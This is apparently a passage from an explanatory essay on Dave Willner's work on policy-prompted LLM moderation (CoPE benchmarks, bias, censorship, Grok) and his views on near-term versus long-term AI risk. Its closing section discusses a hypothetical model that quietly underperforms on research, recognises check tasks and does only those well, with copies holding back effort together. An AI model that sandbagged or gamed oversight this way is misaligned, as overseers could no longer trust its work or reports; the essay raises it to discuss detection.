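CoPE matched or beat a much larger model in every row of the table. But its lead disappears on Ethos, the only outside dataset, where four of the five systems score within two points of each other. CoPE did worst on harassment, where 31% of its flags were wrong. GPT-4o made no wrong flags there but found only 17% of the violations. The paper gives no scores for violent threats or drug sales, although the team trained CoPE on both.

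Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, published in May 2026, compares a second version, CoPE-B, with models newer than GPT-4o on the company's own test set. CoPE-B averaged 0.81 across seven subjects, against 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6. That lead came from toxic speech and violence. On the other five subjects, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both averaged 0.84, and CoPE-B averaged 0.82.

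The toxic speech results give Willner's claim about safety training some support. Zentropi defines toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but 59% of its flags were wrong, as if it were applying a broader definition. The Gemma 4 model that Zentropi trained further to create CoPE-B made a similar mistake before that training and did much better after it. Some of the improvement may come from learning how Zentropi reads policies, since the company made both the training and test labels.

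OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a rival, a pair of open models that take a policy and an item and return a label with written reasoning. When OpenAI gave the larger model several policies at once, it got every label right for 46.3% of items, against 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking. This measure is strict. A model that was right 95% of the time on each of fifteen independent policies would score about the same (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). OpenAI does not say how many policies it used.

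OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-reading models. It uses small, fast classifiers to choose which items get a slower review. A written policy is therefore most useful where rules change quickly or examples are scarce, and a platform with a stable rule and plenty of labels may do better with a classifier trained on those labels.

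CoPE is faster because it returns only a 1 or a 0, without reasons. Willner had criticised older classifiers for giving people only a score, which they could not dispute, and CoPE gives people whose posts it flags even less information. They can still compare their posts with the policy if the platform publishes the version it used. Chakrabarti and colleagues list explanations as future work, but the 2026 model still returns a single digit.

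Zentropi also says that CoPE-B is optimised for American English, answers only one yes-or-no question at a time, and cannot judge whether a claim is true without being given the facts. Willner concedes that a rule such as "this feels creepy" may be too subjective for a machine to apply.

### Teaching people to write policies

If editing a document replaces retraining a classifier, writing the document becomes the scarce skill. Willner and Chakrabarti taught it in a workshop at TrustCon, the trust and safety profession's conference, in 2025. According to *Writing Policy for Prompted Classification LLMs*, a notice for a repeat session from the professional association TSPA, participants would learn how CoPE works, practise writing policies for it and compete to become the "Labeling Guru". Willner thinks experienced policy writers start with an advantage, because the clear writing that thousands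 of contractors need also works well for a model.

Willner gave the opening keynote at Stanford's Trust & Safety Research Conference on 25 September 2025. Bernard reports in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) that he compared current policy development to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". Policy writers have had to guess how moderators would react to a new wording, then wait months to find out. With a model, they can try several wordings on the same posts in an afternoon. Willner also listed questions he could not yet answer, including how well the models work across languages and cultures, and how to manage the more complicated rulebooks they make possible.

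### Taking people off the front line

Willner considers it morally urgent to automate moderation, even with imperfect models. He supports better pay, breaks and psychological care for moderators if there is no alternative, but compares these measures to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could handle the material. He also mentions the "radium girls", factory workers who painted watch faces with radioactive paint and needed to stop working with it. He thinks the argument is even stronger for marginalised groups, because calls for moderators with more cultural knowledge often amount to recruiting the targets of abuse to read it all day.

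Willner expects job losses, particularly at outsourcing companies, and doubts that losing dangerous and toxic jobs is necessarily bad. He predicts more work checking the models' decisions and writing policies. Volunteer moderators on Reddit might supervise a system instead of judging each post, which would let ordinary people run large communities in their spare time.

Moderators have already begun to lose their jobs. Bernard reports that TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI. Willner gave no estimate of how many oversight jobs will replace the lost ones, and platforms that automate to save money will presumably create fewer than they cut. Oversight work also still exposes people to some disturbing content. Vys had to label more than 1,100 pieces of content about self-harm for its golden set, and deliberately included extra examples of the worst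 kind.

### Objections and Willner's replies

Models have biases, and Chakrabarti and colleagues had not systematically checked CoPE for unequal treatment of different groups. At the Stanford conference, Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University reported that language models mistook counterspeech, which quotes a hateful view to oppose it, for the hateful view itself in at least 15–20% of cases. Prompting the models to reason step by step reduced the errors substantially. Willner replies that moderators are biased too, and that their mix of biases changes whenever staff leave, whereas engineers can study and correct a model that stays the same. That is an advantage if somebody does the study. Until then, the same bias applies to every user, and several platforms may share it if they use the same model. Panellists in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights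 Risks* (2025) also worried about power concentrating in the few companies that build the underlying models.

Languages with less training data are a harder problem. OpenAI tested its larger safeguard model on translated exam questions, and at the highest reasoning setting it scored 84% in French but 60% in Yoruba. The questions tested general knowledge rather than moderation, but a model that understands a language poorly is unlikely to moderate it well. Willner answers that human moderation also serves small languages badly, because round-the-clock cover takes at least 21 people and a small language may not produce enough work for them. He thinks models will eventually do better if developers deliberately train them for these languages, but Zentropi has not yet shown this with CoPE.

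A tool that can enforce any policy can also enforce a censor's. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a Freedom House finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured speech. Willner accepts that moderation and censorship use the same technique, but he distinguishes them by who does it, remarking that Mark Zuckerberg owns no prisons. He also argues that the technology is coming anyway, so people should learn to use it well. Zentropi released the first CoPE under a licence designed to restrict harmful uses, but it released CoPE-B under a permissive licence and only discourages its use for surveillance.

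The last objection is that people should be able to have a human decide their case. Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School told the Stanford conference that people trust automated moderators less than human ones, though language models could build trust by explaining their decisions. Willner thinks European rules favouring human review wrongly assume that a person's answer will be better and more satisfying. He would have people oversee the system but would not reserve any category of decision for them. Instead, he would use whichever method gives the best results for those affected. Neither the CoPE paper nor Zentropi's 2026 results include human moderators judging the same items, so they cannot show which method does.

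## How does he weigh present misuse against longer-term AI risk?

In an answer at Harvard in March 2024, Willner said that regulators were paying too much attention to long-term questions and too little to abuse that was already happening. That is still his clearest statement on the subject. He has said little else in public about longer-term AI risk, and apparently nothing in 2026, though a remark in a talk or interview would be easy to miss. The open questions he listed in his Stanford keynote of September 2025, as Bernard reports them, were all about moderation.

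### The answer at Harvard

A law student said politicians had become worried about generative AI much faster than they had about social media, and asked what Willner would tell them not to worry about. Willner replied that regulators were "over focused on long term" questions such as biological risk, which usually means the danger that AI will help somebody make a biological weapon. He thought they had neglected nearer problems, more with image and video generators than with chatbots. Anyone can download an open image model and run it at home, and he said such models could produce large amounts of CSAM and were very hard to control.

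He added that he was not calling the long-term questions unimportant. He urged action on CSAM because people still agree about it, whatever their politics, so the action should not be controversial. That argument is about what governments can get done and doesn't compare the size of the harms. Someone could accept it and still believe that an engineered pandemic would be far worse than anything an image generator can do.

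Another questioner suggested going back to many small platforms with their own rules that people could choose between. Willner liked this for content that people would rather not see, but said it does nothing when the harm comes from other people seeing the content. His example was non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude pictures of a real person made or shared without consent. Victims can't stop others from looking at the pictures by moving to a friendlier platform. He said harms of this kind are "nearly universally" the worst in the content field, and saw no great answer to them without a central authority.

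An open image model running on someone's own computer has no central authority either. A filter such as Zentropi's works only if the service's operator installs it, so Willner's own remedy does little about the problem he wanted regulators to address. Governments could still act against websites that distribute the models or the pictures. Perhaps he had that in mind, but he didn't say so.

### Launch days at OpenAI

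Willner's job at OpenAI had involved questions about both present misuse and longer-term risk. In 2023 he and Todor Markov, a researcher who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4, appeared on a podcast from the Integrity Institute, an organisation for trust and safety workers. The episode's page, *GPT4*, lists topics including the red teaming of GPT-4, the guests' favourite jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to do what it should refuse), and how trust and safety workers could help OpenAI.

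In Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, guest host Sahar Massachi, the institute's executive director, said the same people worked on both big questions and immediate problems. The big questions included how to fix a smiley mask on a shoggoth. (The shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and a popular joke compares a language model to one wearing a friendly face.) The team also had to stop DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, from showing penises on the day it launched. Only the launch had a deadline, so the daily work probably came first, regardless of how important anyone thought it was.

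Massachi also concluded that alignment is integrity work, because it too is about structure, trade-offs and incentives. This goes further than Willner, who argued at Harvard that training a model depends on sorting examples well.

Developers now deal daily with some of the risks that Willner considered long-term in 2024. They limit what their models will say about biological topics, and someone has to write those rules and test them on examples, much as Willner once did for nudity.

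### Meta's chatbot rules

In summer 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sexualised conversations with children. Business Insider later obtained a revised version. Willner discussed the revision with Techdirt editor Mike Masnick on 1 October, in the Ctrl-Alt-Speech podcast episode *Moderating is Such Sweet Sorrow*. He thought the new rules "don't seem great either", and could not tell what some of their distinctions meant.

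He doubted that anyone at Meta had meant harm. He generally avoids blaming such controversies on malice when incompetence would explain them, or on incompetence when people simply lacked time to think. He didn't know whether Meta's staff had been short of time, and thought it more likely that they had faced demands they could not reconcile. His guess, as an outsider who had left the company twelve years earlier, was that they had taken fiction as their model. Novels for teenagers show teenagers kissing, and both versions of Meta's guidance mention *Romeo and Juliet*. A rule-writer looking for precedents might therefore let a chatbot do what a novel may do, and overlook how much it matters that a chatbot replies to its user.

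Willner also separated harms by how much people agree about them. Almost everyone wants platforms to remove spam, CSAM and Islamic State propaganda. But even fan fiction writers have split over sexual content about teenage characters, and there is no agreement yet on what a chatbot should do with it. Where people disagree, a company may have to settle for a crude rule. Facebook once needed to keep holiday photographs of Michelangelo's *David* while removing photographs of naked people, so it reasoned that rocks are not people and can't be naked. As a result, no photograph of a naked person could count as art. Willner defended this as a trade-off, because he saw no way to teach 10,000 moderators the same view of art.

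Masnick asked whether pressure from the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate would lead to better rules. Willner said that having the government yell at people does not generally make them calmer or better at thinking. He also expected politicians to complain later that chatbots refuse too much. His doubts about this pressure are slightly at odds with his wish for regulators to attend to present harms, since they usually do so after a scandal. Vykhrest shares his worry about laws written in a crisis, and cites Germany's NetzDG, a 2017 law on illegal online speech, as an example of one that is too blunt.

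### Grok

Less than four months later, Willner judged another company much more harshly. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had let people create non-consensual intimate images on a large scale. Willner wrote in January 2026 that xAI "did essentially nothing about it until forced" and was still blocking the requests only where the law required it. Regulators were already involved by then, as Tech Policy Press had reported three days earlier in "Regulators Are Going After Grok and X — Just Not Together".

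Willner cited his own filter for undressing requests, which he had drafted in about an hour, as evidence that xAI could have done better. The filter covers only requests to alter an existing picture of a real person, so a service could use it and still allow other sexual content. It catches plain commands as well as requests to repaint one part of a photograph, change its style, or alter the person's body along with the clothes.

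The hour does not include finding the examples or connecting the filter to a working product. And his only set of examples came from X, where people barely tried to disguise what they wanted. Some of them will try harder once a service blocks the obvious wording.

A second dataset would also show how often the filter blocks innocent requests. Suppose it catches 95% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of innocent ones, and that one request in a hundred is abusive. Out of a million requests, it would stop 9,500 of the 10,000 abusive ones but also block 9,900 innocent ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes. Many operators would accept that, since a mistaken block means someone doesn't get an edited photograph, while a missed request may produce a nude picture of a real person. Still, getting the balance right would take more than "an hour's work".

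Willner says platforms allow this abuse because they have "decided not to" stop it. He is probably right about xAI, and there is better evidence for this than his filter. If xAI blocked such requests in some countries, as Willner describes, it must already have had a way to recognise them or switch the feature off, so it chose to allow them elsewhere. xAI also did not need a good filter to stop the abuse. When Google had no precise fix for Gemini's historical pictures in 2024, it suspended the generation of all pictures of people, and xAI could have suspended edits to photographs of people.

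The conclusion is less certain for platforms in general. A small service may not know about the abuse or that a suitable tool exists, and its failure would then be attributed to ignorance or lack of time under Willner's own rule from October. His two judgements are consistent if xAI's case differs because the company knew about the abuse, almost everyone condemns it, and the company had a way to stop it. He relied on the last two in his article, but knowledge matters just as much, because a company can hardly decide to ignore something it hasn't noticed.

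Another way to protect the person depicted is to ask for consent first. On the podcast, Willner and Masnick discussed OpenAI's Sora app, which let people control whether others could make videos of them. Masnick understood that they could also take down videos they disliked. Willner called it a cool idea that would be difficult to scale, and thought it would work least well for someone like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had let anyone make videos of him.

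### Putting the largest risks first

Gabriel Alfour would start instead from catastrophic risks. Using GPT-3 made him increasingly worried about them, and in 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether AI was going to ruin everything, he said that "the most likely answer is yes, unfortunately", though people could do a lot to avoid it. David Krueger, who shares this priority, expects superintelligent AI to be more than another technological upheaval, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* Its interviewer feared that heavy regulation would slow innovation and hand power to the best-connected firms, but found that Krueger had considered many such objections.

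If Alfour or Krueger is even partly right, the size of the harm can outweigh a lot of uncertainty. A measure that cut the chance of a disaster killing a billion people by one percentage point would save ten million lives on average. But nobody can measure that reduction, whereas the operator of a filter can count the requests it stops.

The stronger argument for worrying about longer-term risk is that Willner's method depends on making mistakes and fixing them. When the first moderators in India began removing pictures of people kissing, Facebook could see the mistake and correct it. If people lose control of an AI system more capable than they are, they may not get a chance to fix that mistake.

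The two priorities compete less than Willner's answer at Harvard suggests. If a useful filter really takes an hour to draft, building it takes almost nothing away from research on catastrophic risk. The two sides do compete for legislators' attention, which was the subject of the question he was answering.

Several writers want the two fields to work together. Vykhrest, who moved from trust and safety to a fellowship at the French Center for AI Safety, grants that the most advanced models raise new problems of alignment and autonomy, including possible loss of control. Vykhrest thinks the harms seen so far are probably only the earliest, and partly blames the rivalry between "AI doomers" and "AI ethicists" for the failure to share useful lessons. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* is closer to Willner's view, arguing that the debate dwells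 on the underlying models and neglects the products people use, and that "the most pressing AI risks are not hypothetical".

Some of the shared lessons depend on the harm being limited. Vykhrest advises companies to expect unintended consequences, detect them quickly and respond. That is good advice when a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous answers, but it helps much less with an irreversible failure. Vykhrest's advice to assess risks before building a product applies in both cases.

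### When the model hides something

Willner said that moderation doesn't depend on whether a model truly reasons. But according to Iyer's text of the Harvard talk, he also said he was not dismissing such concerns in a "longer term, more AGI-focused way". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The qualification matters once a model does research instead of sorting posts, because the model could do worse work than it is capable of without saying so. A policy writer can ignore whether a model's reasons are sincere, because they can change the policy and rerun the test to see whether the labels improve. Someone relying on a model's research may have no such test, so it matters much more to them whether the model's account of its work is true.

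Willner's lessons about abusive users have limited use in such a case. They assume that a user is trying to misuse the service and that the company can trust its own system. A filter that detects forbidden content would miss a mediocre piece of research, which contains none. To find the problem, somebody has to compare the work with what the model can do on similar tasks.

His experience of supervising moderators is more useful here. Facebook checked its moderators by giving the same item to several of them. A developer can similarly give one task to several models, or mix in tasks whose answers it already knows. But a capable model may recognise which tasks are checks and do only those properly, and several copies of the same model may all hold back effort in the same way.
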